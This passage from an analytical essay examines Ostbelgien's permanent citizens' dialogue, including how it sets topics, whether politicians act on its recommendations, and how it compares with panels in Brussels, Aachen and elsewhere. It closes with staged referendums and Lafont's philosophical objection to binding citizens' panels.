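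The Christian Democrats, then the largest opposition party, thought the plan went too far and preferred panels called for particular occasions. Vivant, an anti-system party, complained that it required too little of politicians after a panel had reported. Both nevertheless voted for the decree (a regional law) on 25 February 2019, and it passed unanimously. Niessen and Reuchamps think that opposing more citizen participation would have been risky for any party with an election three months away. They also acknowledge that politicians and experts started, designed and introduced the scheme without public demand.

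### From a topic to a reply

Under the original decree, the Citizens' Council has 24 members who serve for 18 months, with a third replaced every six months. The permanent secretary, a parliamentary employee who organises the process, draws members by lot from people who have already served on an assembly. No one qualified in 2019, so the first Council combined six party nominees, six members of the childcare panel and 12 newly drawn residents.

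Council members are former assembly members, so they bring experience. But they also accepted an invitation that most people decline, then agreed to serve for another year and a half, so the Council is probably even less typical of the population than the assemblies are.

The Council's most important power is choosing the topics. The government, the parliamentary groups, any two Council members or 100 residents could propose one. The topic had to fall within the region's powers, unless the parliament's Bureau, where all the parties agree on the parliamentary agenda, made an exception. The Council decides by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority, and then sets the assembly's size, timetable and budget. For 2019 the parliament gave the whole scheme €90,000, a little over one euro per resident.

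Each assembly has 25 to 50 members aged 16 or over, including foreign residents, with quotas for age, sex, place of residence and social background. Members receive €64 for a meeting of less than four hours and twice that for a longer one (2019 rates). They aim for consensus. If they can't reach it, a recommendation needs four fifths of the votes, with at least four fifths of the members present. The report then includes minority opinions in an annex.

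The parliament then has to deal with the recommendations in a fixed order:

1. Members of the assembly present them at a public meeting of the responsible parliamentary committee, with the minister.
2. The committee and the minister write an opinion on each recommendation, saying whether and how they will carry it out. They must give reasons for any refusal.
3. The committee discusses this opinion with the assembly's members at a second public meeting.
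4. A third public meeting, due within a year of the second, reviews what the politicians have done. In the meantime, the permanent secretary keeps the Council informed.

Unlike in Ireland, every assembly's report goes to a committee, and the politicians must defend any refusal in front of the people who made the recommendation.

After five years the parliament amended the decree, with the support of all the parties. *The Ostbelgien Model* (Velghe, Bottin and colleagues, 2025) reports that it dropped the requirement for 100 signatures, which residents' proposals had rarely met, and replaced the target of one to three assemblies a year with five per parliamentary term. At least one topic must now come from the Bureau. Stephan Pesch of the regional broadcaster BRF reports that the Council may choose that topic from three suggestions, and that the parliament also changed the length of Council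 members' terms to match the assemblies.

Politicians are more likely to want advice on the Bureau's topic, because it should concern something they plan to work on. But the Bureau's topic also weakens one of the model's most unusual features, that politicians had no control over what the assemblies discussed. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, could still describe the model that way in 2022.

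### Integration: 34 months from proposal to debate

The fifth assembly, on the integration of immigrants, shows how long a full cycle can take. *You can never do enough for integration*, by Mehr Demokratie, a German association that campaigns for more direct democracy, follows the assembly from the start. The Council asked the public for topics in May 2022 and on 21 January 2023 chose this one, which a resident had proposed. It considered the topic too broad to cover in a few meetings but decided to let the assembly narrow it down.

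Of 1,000 residents invited at random, 28 took part in five sessions between April and June. They heard from experts and refugees, and some of the members were immigrants. On 21 June they gave the parliament 27 recommendations, including more language courses, free homework help for disadvantaged children and an ombudsperson to settle conflicts. They also wanted the region to press the federal government for faster decisions on residence for qualified refugees, because the region can't make those decisions itself.

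The parliament published its opinion on 8 November 2023, less than five months later. The committee discussed a draft of the implementation report with the assembly's members on 12 February 2025, about 15 months after the opinion, although the rules allow one year. An election in June 2024 and a change of government came in between. The full parliament debated the report on 24 March 2025, nearly three years after the call for topics.

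According to BRF, José Grommes of Paasch's party said in that debate that much was already being done and that politicians could not carry out every recommendation as written. Mechtilde Neuens, a Socialist who had taken part in the citizens' dialogue before entering parliament, added that one year was sometimes too short. The parties disagreed about integration. Vivant's speaker complained about immigrants who refused to integrate, and the Greens' speaker objected. But the parties agreed that an assembly could handle a sensitive subject.

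By then the government had acted on several recommendations, including those on teacher training, translation in schools and support for employers and volunteers. In January 2026 an intermediate German course opened in the town of St. Vith, along with a mentoring programme for immigrants seeking work and two supervised flats for young people. Mehr Demokratie notes that the government links several of these measures to the assembly. The government carried out other recommendations only in part or not at all, in some cases because they were outside the region's powers.

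It is harder to say what would have happened without the assembly. Ostbelgien already had an integration law and an advice centre, and the permanent secretary, Anna Stuers, described the recommendations mostly as detailed suggestions for improving existing services. The assembly probably influenced which improvements came first, but there is much less reason to think that it changed the direction of integration policy.

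### Seven assemblies

Seven assemblies had reported by March 2026. The outcomes in the table come from Mehr Demokratie's *Citizens' Dialogue in East Belgium with impact*, and the later dates come from the records of *Ausschuss III* and *Ausschuss IV*, two committees of the Parliament of the German-speaking Community.

| | Topic | Date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Care | 2020 | Scholarships for trainee nurses; relatives' councils in care homes |
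| 2 | Inclusion in schools | 2021 | Advisory board for people with disabilities |
| 3 | Affordable housing | Reported February 2022 | Changes based on 20 proposals |
| 4 | Digital skills | 2022 | Government digital strategy, which took up several recommendations |
| 5 | Integration of immigrants | April–June 2023 | Language, mentoring and housing measures |
| 6 | Pupils' emotional skills | Reported November 2024 | Parliament adopted the final report in March 2026 |
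| 7 | Quality of life in old age | Reported November 2025 | Committees replied in March 2026 |

These topics are fairly conventional. No party in Ostbelgien needed help to start talking about nursing or housing, the way Irish politicians did with abortion. The limits of the region's powers and the original signature rule partly explain this. In the first round, only care and inclusion collected enough support, so they became the first two topics.

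### Who accepts, and who stays

The Council's acceptance rate is high for such panels. Niessen and Reuchamps report that 115 of the 1,000 residents invited to join the first Council in 2019 accepted (11.5%), compared with an average of about 5% elsewhere. The Bertelsmann Stiftung put the rate at just over 9% in 2022. About nine in ten invitees still decline, so the usual doubts about self-selection apply.

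A small population also makes it easier to invite a large share of residents. If the parliament sent 1,000 invitations for each of the seven assemblies, as it did for the one on integration, it has written to about one resident in 11. A country of ten million would have to send more than 900,000 letters to reach the same share.

The second assembly, on inclusion in schools, had serious trouble keeping its members. In *Observation report on the second citizens' assembly of the permanent citizens' dialogue*, Niessen, Gebauer and colleagues (2022) counted 24 people at the first session, 22 at the second, 13 at the third and 14 at the last. Of those 14, one was under 25 and four were between 25 and 55, so the other nine must have been over 55. Most absentees said they were ill with Covid-19 or worried about catching it.

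The members who remained worked hard, but they were no longer a cross-section of the region. If they had failed to agree, they might not have been able to vote, because a vote required four fifths of the members to be present and only 14 of the original 24 were. The researchers suggested starting with more people and postponing any session with fewer than 15. The later assembly on integration began with 28, only four more.

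### What the observers saw in the room

Niessen and colleagues praised the moderator and said that members questioned the experts critically, sometimes almost harshly. On the later weekends, many members argued knowledgeably. But one person hadn't spoken by the second weekend, the programme left little time for discussion between presentations, and the assembly heard from hardly any disabled people and no disabled children. Too few members returned the researchers' questionnaires to show how typical the observers' impressions were.

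Gebauer, Sautter and colleagues, in *Agenda-setting and Monitoring Citizens' Assemblies*, were more critical of the first two assemblies. They found that members relied heavily on the moderator and the permanent secretary. The secretary drew up the shortlist of experts, nearly all of them local, and the members didn't ask for others. When the pandemic interrupted the meetings, the moderator restarted them with a summary that focused on the experts' points and left out most of the citizens'.

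Nobody briefed the members on which laws the region could pass or what services it already offered, so politicians could reject a recommendation as outside their powers or unnecessary. According to the observation report *Beobachtungsbericht zur zweiten Bürgerversammlung des Permanenten Bürgerdialogs*, some members of the housing assembly felt overwhelmed by the breadth of the subject, but a meeting with a parliamentary working group near the end helped them set priorities.

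The wider public has heard much less about the model. A study in April 2020 found that only half the population knew it existed, and the Bertelsmann Stiftung says that regional media gave it little coverage. The figure is old and dates from the scheme's first year, before any assembly had finished, but it is still low for a place where many people know a member of parliament personally.

### How many recommendations did politicians accept?

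Gebauer and colleagues used the parliament's final reports to sort the replies to the first two assemblies. They did not count one of the 14 recommendations on care.

| Reply | Care | Inclusion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted in full | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| Accepted with minor changes | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Accepted with major changes | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Exists already, but people should know more about it | 4 | 2 | 6 |
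| Exists already, and is sufficient | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Refused | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Total | 13 | 31 | 44 |

Politicians accepted 26 of the 44 recommendations (59%) in some form, but only 15 (34%) without major changes and 8 (18%) in full. The 34% figure seems fairest, since a major change could turn a recommendation into something quite different.

The care assembly's first recommendation, for example, was to create several routes into nursing, with easy transfers between them, to compete with training in Germany. The government and the parliament replied that they couldn't act without Belgium's French- and Dutch-speaking communities, and they worried that standards would fall. They agreed with the citizens that there was a shortage of nurses, but proposed instead to make it easier for people with lower care qualifications to train further.

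Mehr Demokratie counts 41 recommendations from the first four assemblies that the parliament adopted, in whole or in modified form, and that had some effect. It gives no total, but the first three assemblies alone produced about 90 (14 on care, 31 on inclusion and, according to Mehr Demokratie's *45 ideas on the future of housing*, 45 on housing). So fewer than half had an effect, even by this generous definition. That is respectable for an advisory body, and better than many of the Irish assemblies' recommendations fared.

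### Were the accepted ideas already policy?

A high acceptance rate would be weak evidence of impact if panels mostly recommended what ministers intended to do anyway. Gebauer and colleagues therefore define impact as the ability to change or propose legislation that politicians had not already passed or planned, and the results are much weaker by that standard.

Of the eight fully accepted recommendations, the paper names six that fitted the government's existing reforms, plans or aims. Two concerned the training of teachers and school managers, which the government was already reforming, and one concerned carers' working conditions. The other three asked for better communication with the public, which the government had not explicitly planned but which suited its wider aims.

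If those three, the remaining two and all seven that needed only minor changes are counted as new, the total is 12 of 44. So at most about a quarter of the recommendations were accepted more or less intact and clearly added to what the government already planned. The true share could well be lower, because the analysis doesn't show how many of the seven also matched existing plans.

Pay in the care sector shows why lists of successes should be read cautiously. Mehr Demokratie lists an average pay rise of around 12% among the developments that followed the assembly's request for better working conditions. But the government was already reforming working conditions, and employers short of nurses had their own reason to pay more. The nursing scholarships, which graduates must repay if they go to work outside the region, are somewhat better evidence of the assembly's influence, because it had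 specifically asked for lower training costs.

Carnegie UK's *The Ostbelgien Model* credits the assemblies with a ban on smartphones in schools. One assembly proposed a partial ban in 2022, and a later one argued for a total ban, which took effect in 2025. This is the clearest case of assemblies returning to a subject until politicians acted. But many other governments were restricting phones in schools at about the same time, so Ostbelgien might have done so without the assemblies.

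A recommendation that matches existing plans can still help by protecting a reform from budget cuts or moving it up a minister's list of priorities. Neither effect would appear in this kind of count. The count also covers only the first two assemblies, which met during the pandemic.

### A duty to reply is not a duty to act

The decree obliges politicians to give a reasoned answer but not to carry out any recommendation, which was Vivant's complaint in 2019. Belgian constitutional law leaves little room for a stronger obligation. Robert Bosch Stiftung's *Country report Belgium* (2024) explains that citizen participation must remain consultative and that elected representatives take the final decision.

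This still makes the coupling tight, because politicians can't simply ignore a report. The Irish government also promised replies but left some topics unanswered. In Ostbelgien all seven assemblies have received a reply, although the final report on integration was late. A legal duty with a fixed sequence of meetings seems to work better than a general promise, though Ostbelgien's parliament also has an easier job, with 25 members and roughly one report a year.

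Citizens need reasons for a refusal in order to dispute it. They can check, for example, a claim that a service already exists or that the region lacks the power to act. But the duty to reply does not require a detailed answer. It allowed politicians to dismiss three of the recommendations on inclusion by saying only that existing policy was enough.

Face-to-face meetings don't guarantee a good exchange either. During the follow-up on care, some Council members met an elected official about nurses' training, found the official "ill-prepared and unwilling to openly engage", and resigned. At the last parliamentary meeting on the subject, politicians accused them of giving up, while the citizen who had argued for the change accused the politicians of "sheer unwillingness". Afterwards, politicians invited the Council to committee meetings more often and talked to it more. Inclusion caused no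 comparable row, even though politicians refused nine of the recommendations on it outright.

### Does permanence give a panel power?

A temporary assembly disbands just as politicians begin to deal with its report, whereas Ostbelgien's permanent Council can still ask them questions a year later. The original decree provided only for information about progress, but Velghe and colleagues find that the Council has gone further by arranging informal meetings with ministers and committee chairs and sending representatives to committee sessions.

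The Council can also learn from earlier mistakes and make modest improvements between assemblies, which a one-off panel cannot do. After politicians complained that recommendations were vague or described things that already existed, organisers encouraged later assemblies to explain the reasons for their recommendations, so that lawmakers could pursue the aim even where they could not adopt the exact proposal. The second assembly, unlike the first, received the committees' replies before the meeting, and its members were better prepared to argue.

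Permanence also has drawbacks. Following up two assemblies at once overwhelmed the first Council members, who decided to hold only one a year. They also relied on the permanent secretary for suggestions about how to do the job, so much of the scheme's continuity depends on a parliamentary employee. The members change so often that somebody else has to remember what happened, so this reliance isn't necessarily bad, but it makes the Council less independent than its legal powers suggest.

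The strongest evidence for permanence is that Ostbelgien's scheme continued through the 2024 election and a change of government. The decree requires assemblies, so a parliament that wanted to stop them would have to amend the decree or openly break it.

The Council still can't make politicians do what they don't want to do. It can keep a proposal in front of them and make refusing it more embarrassing, which probably helps most with proposals they mildly like but might forget. The evidence can't separate the effect of the Council's permanence from the effects of the region's size or the goodwill of the politicians who created the scheme. A better test would compare similar recommendations from permanent and temporary panels, excluding those that were already government policy.

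### Choices in Brussels, Paris and Luxembourg

Other governments have borrowed from Ostbelgien's model, but their versions differ mainly in who sets the agenda, who sits on the panel and how politicians must respond. About a year after Ostbelgien's model began, the Brussels regional parliament chose a quite different design, deliberative committees in which 45 randomly selected citizens and 15 members of parliament write recommendations together. In Luxembourg, *Can Citizen Participation Be Institutionalised?* (El Herfi, Kies and Paulis, 2025) examines the feasibility of a permanent national scheme. The parliament's research unit published the study, and parliamentarians discussed it in February 2026.

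| | Ostbelgien | Brussels committees | Luxembourg study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the agenda? | Citizens' Council, with at least one topic from the parliament's Bureau | Parliament | A permanent citizens' council could propose topics |
| Who sits? | Residents drawn by lot | 45 citizens drawn by lot and 15 members of parliament | Residents drawn by lot, possibly with politicians |
| What reply do politicians owe? | Reasons for each refusal, then a review within a year | Parliament runs its own follow-up | Reasoned replies, with citizens involved in the follow-up |

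The Paris model is closer to Ostbelgien's. In October 2021 the city council voted to set up a standing process that, the Bertelsmann Stiftung notes, can also evaluate past policies and choose the theme of the city's participatory budget, the money that residents decide how to spend. Evaluating past policies is a useful addition, since a standing body can see how a measure turned out. Aachen, just across the German border from Ostbelgien, adapted the model by letting the public vote on topics.

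Control of the agenda matters most for subjects politicians would rather avoid. A parliament that chooses every topic can leave those subjects out, as Irish governments could, but it is also more likely to be interested in the citizens' answers. It can also choose no topics. Missions Publiques' *Belgium* warned after the 2024 elections that a new majority in Brussels might keep the mechanism but not start any committees. Ostbelgien's compromise, in which parliament supplies some topics and citizens the rest, looks sensible as long as parliament's share stays small.

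Including politicians should make follow-up more likely, because some of the people who must act on the recommendations helped write them. The Bertelsmann Stiftung regards this as a strength of the Brussels model, although it does not compare results. However, 15 experienced politicians may steer 45 newcomers or discourage them from proposing anything a party leader would dislike.

Niessen and colleagues suggested a compromise for Ostbelgien, in which citizens would meet alone for the first two or three weekends and politicians would then join them. Members could form their own views first and still learn about legal obstacles before finishing their recommendations. The housing assembly's useful meeting with politicians is some evidence for the idea, which deserves a proper trial. It might have kept the care assembly from recommending a training system that the government said it couldn't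 introduce alone.

Who sits on a citizens' panel is unusually important in Luxembourg, where foreign nationals make up 47% of the population and can't vote in national elections. A panel drawn from all residents would include many people whom parliament doesn't formally represent. El Herfi and colleagues compared eight models and describe Ostbelgien's as the most legally and politically integrated, but they conclude that no foreign model would fit Luxembourg without changes. They recommend an independent body, a firm legal basis and clear procedures for replies.

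Luxembourg's politicians were divided when they discussed the study on 2 February 2026. According to the minutes, the Chambre des Députés' *Procès-verbal de la réunion du 02 février 2026* (2026), Sven Clement of the Pirate Party said that the country had run enough pilot projects and should make participation permanent. Fred Keup of the conservative ADR feared that a permanent body would compete with parliament and weaken it. Asked about public scepticism, the researchers blamed it mainly on a lack of follow-up and poor communication. The committee then ran out of time and postponed its discussion of a proposed Citizens' Chamber.

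## What happens when the mass public acts before the panel?

The German city of Aachen copied much of Ostbelgien's model but now lets all residents vote on the topic before the panel meets. In Ireland and Oregon, the panel met before the mass vote.

The public can act early by suggesting topics, signing a petition, commenting online or voting to narrow a list of options. In principle this makes it harder for politicians to keep awkward subjects off the agenda, and people may pay more attention to a panel they helped to start. The main danger is that the people who take part early are an unrepresentative or organised minority.

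### Aachen's online votes

Aachen's council set up its permanent panel in March 2022. For the first panel, in 2023, the city invited 3,500 randomly chosen residents and drew the 56 members from the 367 who replied, according to Mehr Demokratie's *Making Aachen fit for the future*.

For the first three panels, residents suggested topics on the city's website, and each suggestion needed 125 supporters there to advance. A steering committee then cut the list to five or six, and a committee of councillors made the final choice. The table uses figures from the City of Aachen.

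| Year | Residents' suggestions | Reached 125 supporters | Topic | Who made the final choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 58 | 17 | Reviving the city centre for shopping | Councillors |
| 2024 | 61 | 33 | Making Aachen attractive to families | Councillors |
| 2025 | 42 | 24 | Balanced mobility | Councillors |
| 2026 | No fixed threshold | – | A cleaner city | Residents, online |

Few people took part. The City of Aachen's *Themenauswahl für den Bürger\*innenrat 2025* (2025) lists 402 supporters for the most popular suggestion of 2025, a cleaner city. The published counts for all the suggestions add up to 6,158, but some people probably backed more than one, so between 402 and 6,158 people took part. That is between 0.2% and 3.3% of the 185,023 people eligible to vote in that September's local election, in which 109,015 voted, according to wahlergebnisse.nrw's *Vorläufiges Ergebnis Kommunalwahlen*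 (2025). The runner-up, on staff shortages in daycare centres, had 294 supporters. The parents at a few daycare centres could have put it first by recruiting another 109.

Instead of either, the councillors picked a question about balancing the needs of different road users, which came from the city administration and so needed no supporters. The topic still had public support. Eight of the 24 successful suggestions concerned transport, from bringing back trams to reducing the number of cars in the centre, and together they had 1,568 expressions of support. Transport ranked lower partly because its supporters were split among these suggestions, so somebody had to group similar suggestions before the counts meant much.

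In the winter of 2025–26 the city changed the rules. Officials now collect residents' suggestions and write a list of questions linked to decisions the city has to make. The party groups on the council may object to a question if they give reasons, and residents then choose one online. According to *New rules for citizens' assemblies in Aachen*, officials complained that earlier topics had often been too general or unrelated to any pending decision, which made the recommendations hard to carry out. The 2023 panel, for example, made 75 recommendations on the city centre, ranging from drinking fountains to a rule that an application succeeds automatically if the city misses its deadline to reply.

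In the 2026 vote, residents chose cleanliness, which councillors had passed over a year earlier. The panel met on four Saturdays in September and made ten recommendations, which the council expects to receive in January 2027. Neither of the City of Aachen's two announcements of the results, *Wie wird Aachen sauberer?* and *Ein sauberes Aachen ist Gemeinschaftsaufgabe* (2026), gives the turnout in that vote.

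Residents now make the final choice of topic but have less control over which topics make the list. Previously, a suggestion with 125 supporters was guaranteed to reach the steering committee, but officials can now leave it out. The new rules probably make the city more likely to act on a panel's advice. They also make a panel less likely to get a subject that politicians would prefer to avoid, and none of the four topics so far looks like one.

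### A petition for a panel in Flanders

The Green party in Flanders, Belgium's Dutch-speaking region, proposed a stronger right. Under its bill, which came out of a debate on democratic reform in 2017 and early 2018, 80,000 people could have demanded a citizens' assembly on any subject within the region's powers. Anybody could then have joined an online discussion, and the assembly would have started with a summary of it. The members would have been 75 residents drawn by lot, 25 members of parliament and up to five of the petition's organisers. They could have amended the petitioners' proposal before it went to parliament, which would have held a public hearing and could still have refused it.

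The threshold of 80,000 signatures was high but probably within reach of a well-organised group. In 2009, campaigners in Antwerp alone collected 66,158 signatures for a local referendum on a new bridge. The assembly was meant to check such groups, because petitioners who reached the threshold would still have had to persuade a cross-section of people, most of whom hadn't signed.

To stop the politicians from dominating, the bill required majorities of both the whole assembly and the 75 residents. No proposal could pass without the support of most residents, but one that most residents supported could still fail. If all 25 politicians voted no and all five organisers voted yes, a proposal would have needed the votes of at least 48 residents (64%) to reach the required 53 of 105.

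Only the Greens voted for the bill. In the same session, parliament almost unanimously passed a non-binding resolution encouraging the government to experiment with citizens' assemblies, but it had little effect. The most likely explanation is that most parties liked panels they could choose to hold but disliked ones that citizens could force on them. Some may also have objected to the details. Voting no also carried little political risk, since the press barely covered the vote and no outside movement was campaigning for the bill. By contrast, both campaigners and leading politicians supported Ostbelgien's scheme.

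### New Zealand votes twice

A petition can put a subject on the agenda, but a vote in stages lets the whole electorate help choose the proposal. *Building a Better Referendum* (McKay, 2019) describes how New Zealand changed its electoral system this way, though without a panel.

In an advisory referendum in 1992, voters said on one ballot paper whether they wanted to keep the existing system, in which each district elects one member and the candidate with the most votes wins, and which of four alternatives they would prefer. Nearly 85% wanted a change, and 70% chose mixed-member proportional representation, or MMP, in which people vote for both a local candidate and a party. In 1993 MMP beat the existing system in a binding referendum, with 53.9% of the vote.

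The drop from 85% support for reform to 54% within a year overstates MMP's loss, because the 85% includes people who wanted one of the other three systems. If supporters of change chose among the alternatives in the same proportions as everyone else, about 60% of voters (0.85 × 0.70) wanted both change and MMP in 1992. On that assumption, support for MMP fell by about six points, a fairly ordinary loss over a campaign.

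McKay cites research suggesting that the government offered four alternatives to split the reformers' vote and save the old system. If so, the plan failed badly. This is probably the best example of early mass participation producing a result the people in charge had tried to avoid, although the second vote was close and could easily have gone the other way.

New Zealand used the same design in 2011, when 56.2% voted to keep MMP, so the planned second vote never took place. It reversed the order when it considered a new national flag. Voters ranked five alternative flags in 2015 but could not choose to keep the existing flag until 2016, when 56.6% preferred it to the winning alternative.

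McKay favours the flag design because voters have to consider the alternatives seriously before they can reject change, and the process can't end after the first vote. But people who want no change must either help choose a replacement they don't want or sit out the first vote. The country may also hold two national votes before learning that most people were happy with what they had.

### The iterated popular vote

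McKay's proposal, which he calls an iterated popular vote, adds a panel to this kind of staged referendum. He leaves several details open, but a full sequence could go like this:

1. The government or a group of petitioners proposes at least two alternatives to the current law.
2. A panel studies them and publishes its advice. It might also have the right to add an alternative of its own.
3. After a campaign, the electorate chooses one alternative.
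4. A panel compares the winner with the current law and reports to the voters.
5. After another campaign, the electorate chooses between the two.

In New Zealand, a panel could have explained the four unfamiliar voting systems before the 1992 referendum and warned voters if similar options were likely to split the vote. After that referendum, it could have compared only MMP and the existing system, so that voters in 1993 would have had a report on the choice they faced. With a single referendum, a panel has to do both jobs at once, or somebody else has to narrow the options first.

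McKay doesn't settle whether the same people should sit on both panels. Returning members already know the subject, which saves time and money. But they may defend their earlier advice, particularly if the voters have just rejected it, and lobbyists have had months to find them. If the first vote went against the first panel's advice, a new panel that starts with the first panel's report seems safer.

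Nobody has run the whole sequence as a planned process. The closest case is Duncan and North Cowichan, two neighbouring municipalities in British Columbia. In 2014 their voters voted on whether to fund a study of a merger. A citizens' assembly carried out the study and recommended merging. The merger then needed approval from voters in a referendum, from both councils and from the provincial cabinet. The authorities added these steps one at a time, so voters in 2014 didn't know that a panel would follow.

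A second vote also depends on politicians allowing it. Iceland planned two referendums on a new constitution, after two large one-day meetings of citizens had discussed its values and an elected council had written a draft. Voters approved the draft in 2012, but elected officials cancelled the second referendum.

Voting again on a panel's proposal doesn't necessarily build support. McKay suggests that when a proposal narrowly fails, the panel's backing can be a reason to hold another vote. British Columbia held a second vote in 2009, and support fell sharply. But no panel met between the two votes, so this only partly tests his idea.

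A panel can give voters several pages of reasons, but it gets only percentages back from them. It learns that 70% preferred MMP, but not whether those voters wanted fairer results, disliked the big parties or simply recognised the name.

### Getting thousands of comments into one room

Organisers can learn people's reasons by collecting comments online. *Connecting Voices* (Nahr, Farrow and colleagues, 2026) lists ways to combine this with a panel. Hendrik Nahr works for Make.org, and his co-author Wietse Van Ransbeeck runs Go Vocal. Both organisations provide participation platforms, and the paper's examples include projects by both. The paper assumes that linking panels with online participation is valuable, so it is more useful as a guide to the options than as evidence that they work.

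| Decision | Options | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| When people contribute | Before, during or after the panel | Late comments can't shape the question |
| Login | Required, partial or none | A login helps to verify users but puts many people off |
| Analysis | People, software or both | Summaries can lose unusual but important points |
| Delivery to the panel | Presentation, report or live dashboard | Members need time to understand it |
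| Final decision | Panel, online vote or analysts | An online vote may overturn the panel's conclusions |

Germany's Forum gegen Fakes, a project on disinformation led by the Bertelsmann Stiftung, alternated between the mass public and a panel. More than 197,000 people took part in an online consultation, a citizens' assembly in Berlin developed recommendations, and the public could then vote on refined proposals. The final report went to the interior ministry. Nahr and colleagues don't report how many of the recommendations began as online suggestions, the figure that would best show whether the consultation mattered.

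The paper argues that large numbers make the results more representative, but later concedes, correctly, that numbers alone don't guarantee this. Suppose the public is evenly divided on a rule, and its supporters are twice as likely as its opponents to visit the website. Supporters will then make up about two thirds of the participants, whether 200 people take part or 200,000. Organisers should therefore use online comments to find arguments and topics, and a random-sample survey to measure how many people agree.

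Organised campaigns are less of a problem if the panel uses comments this way, because a thousand copies of the same letter contain one argument and analysts can group them together. In a vote on topics, the same campaign would bring a thousand votes, enough to have won easily in Aachen in 2025.

The panel may also never use most of what people send. One member of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly would have needed about 217 hours to read the 13,000 submissions on abortion at a minute each. Members instead got a random sample, which was a fair way to reduce the reading but had the same bias as the full set of submissions. Or the panel may start before the public has finished responding. For England's ten-year health plan, the website was open from October 2024 to March 2025 while face-to-face events were under way, so people at the early events could not have seen the full online results.

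Early participation could still make a panel better known. McKay reports that about 80% of Ontarians didn't know about their province's assembly on electoral reform, whereas about 60% of British Columbians had heard of theirs by the end of the campaign. British Columbia had mailed a short report to every household. In a city of Aachen's size, an online vote with a few thousand participants is unlikely to reach as large a share of residents, so a city that wants residents to know about its panel should probably write to them as well.

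Organisers could test fairly easily whether mass input improves a panel's work by giving the summary of online comments to half the discussion tables, chosen at random, and letting the others start without it. If both halves then drafted much the same recommendations, the comments probably added little.

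## Do people who were not selected accept the result?

Only a few dozen people sit on the panel, even when thousands take part in an online consultation or a mass vote. Philosophers disagree about whether everyone else has good reason to accept the panel's decisions, and survey researchers have studied whether people actually accept them.

### Lafont's objection

The best-known argument against binding panels comes from Cristina Lafont, a philosopher at Northwestern University, who made it in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) and later in her book *Democracy Without Shortcuts*. In outline, it goes like this:

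1. Citizens govern themselves only if they can regard the laws they must obey as their own.
2. When other people decide, a citizen can regard the decision as her own only if she has some reason to expect them to decide as she would after thinking it through.
3. Voters can have such a reason to trust a politician, because they choose one who shares their aims and can remove that person later. They neither choose a panel's members nor have any power to remove them.
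4. A panel's members usually still disagree after hearing the same evidence, so an outsider can't tell whether she would have joined the majority or the minority.
5. A binding panel therefore asks outsiders to defer blindly, which makes the political system less democratic even if the panel decides well.

Lafont uses "blindly" in a narrow sense, which she explains in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts* (2020). Somebody who knows nothing about a technical subject isn't deferring blindly if she follows an organisation whose values she shares. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin does defer blindly, because she has no idea what the candidate will decide. A person who trusts Planned Parenthood on reproductive health can't also trust the Pro-Life Action League, and a representative panel should include people who agree with each.

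Defenders of binding panels usually say that a panel decides well because its members study the question, and that it speaks for the public because its members resemble the public. Lafont thinks these claims undermine each other. If the goal is good decisions, a group of experts might do better than a cross-section of residents. Studying the question also makes members less like the public, because the point of a panel is to let them change their minds.

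Lafont tests this on an example from the philosopher Philip Pettit. A country has lenient sentencing that works well, until an offender on community service commits a horrific crime. Politicians demand harsher sentences to win votes, and an angry public agrees. Pettit would have a commission of experts and ordinary citizens oversee sentencing. Lafont replies that this would leave public opinion as easy to inflame as before. Europeans reject the death penalty so firmly that politicians would struggle to revive it, and she thinks only an informed public can provide that kind of protection. Her approach can be slow, however. Oregon voters raised minimum sentences in 2010 against their panel's advice, and one campaign was evidently not long enough to change their minds.

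### Equal chances, and the right to take power back

Hélène Landemore, the political theorist who wrote *Open Democracy*, argues that unelected citizens can also represent people democratically. A lottery gives everybody an equal chance of a seat, so citizens can take turns representing each other. *Representing and Being Represented in Turn*, a symposium on her book by Mansbridge et al., presents her as wanting to replace elected bodies in some cases and supplement them in others. Her panels would answer to the public by explaining their decisions. In the same symposium, the law scholar Ethan Leib asks how explanations alone can make up for the power to vote somebody out.

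Taking turns is also hardly possible in a large country, where a lottery in practice gives everyone an equal but tiny chance of power. Ireland would need about 30,000 years to give everybody a seat if it drew a new assembly of 99 every year from three million adults.

Jane Mansbridge replies differently, arguing that deference isn't blind if citizens have authorised a panel and can withdraw its authority. Lafont answers that citizens could authorise a dictator on the same terms and would still not be governing themselves. *Democracy Without Shortcuts, A Critique. #2* (Equality by Lot, 2024) suggests pairing a chamber chosen by lot with an elected one, so that the public could scrutinise the first chamber's bills when they reached the second. This is sensible, but it answers Lafont mainly by no longer having the panel decide alone.

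Robert Goodin's reply seems more promising. Under certain conditions, majority rule gets each person her own way more often than any other method, so someone who accepts majority decisions for that reason is not deferring blindly. Lafont agrees about that case, but she still holds that a citizen has no more reason to think a panel's majority shares her values than to think its minority does.

Lafont's objection is too strong as a general claim. Suppose a representative panel of 100 studies a question and splits 70 to 30. An outsider with no idea which side she would have taken has about a 70% chance of agreeing with the majority, so she has good reason to expect to agree. But most people know something about themselves that helps them predict their side. A devout Catholic thinking about a panel on abortion can guess that she would have been among the 30, so the overall odds give her no reason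 to expect agreement. The objection is strongest for people who can predict that they will be in the minority, especially if this happens on many subjects.

### Does a final vote answer the objection?

A referendum after the panel addresses the most obvious part of the complaint, because the panel no longer binds anybody. But if voters never hear the panel's reasons, they vote with the same uninformed opinions as before, and the panel has achieved little. If they follow its recommendation without looking at the reasons, they defer to it much as they would to a binding panel.

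The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren recommend that people who have no view and no time to form one follow the panel. Lafont objects that this can distort the result. She imagines a proposal that would have won 65% of the vote but gets 80% because people with no opinion copied the panel. The proposal's opponents would then face a false impression of overwhelming support.

That is a drawback, but a smaller one than being bound by a panel. Voters who distrust the panel can vote the other way, and those who ignore it may copy a party or an advertisement instead.

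A referendum also does little for the people who lose it. Lafont thinks accepting whatever most voters decide is just as blind as accepting whatever most panel members decide. Where fundamental rights are at stake, she wants the losing side to be able to go to court, where it at least gets reasons it can challenge later. Voters in a secret ballot give no reasons, but a panel's published report can provide some, so the panel and the referendum complement each other.

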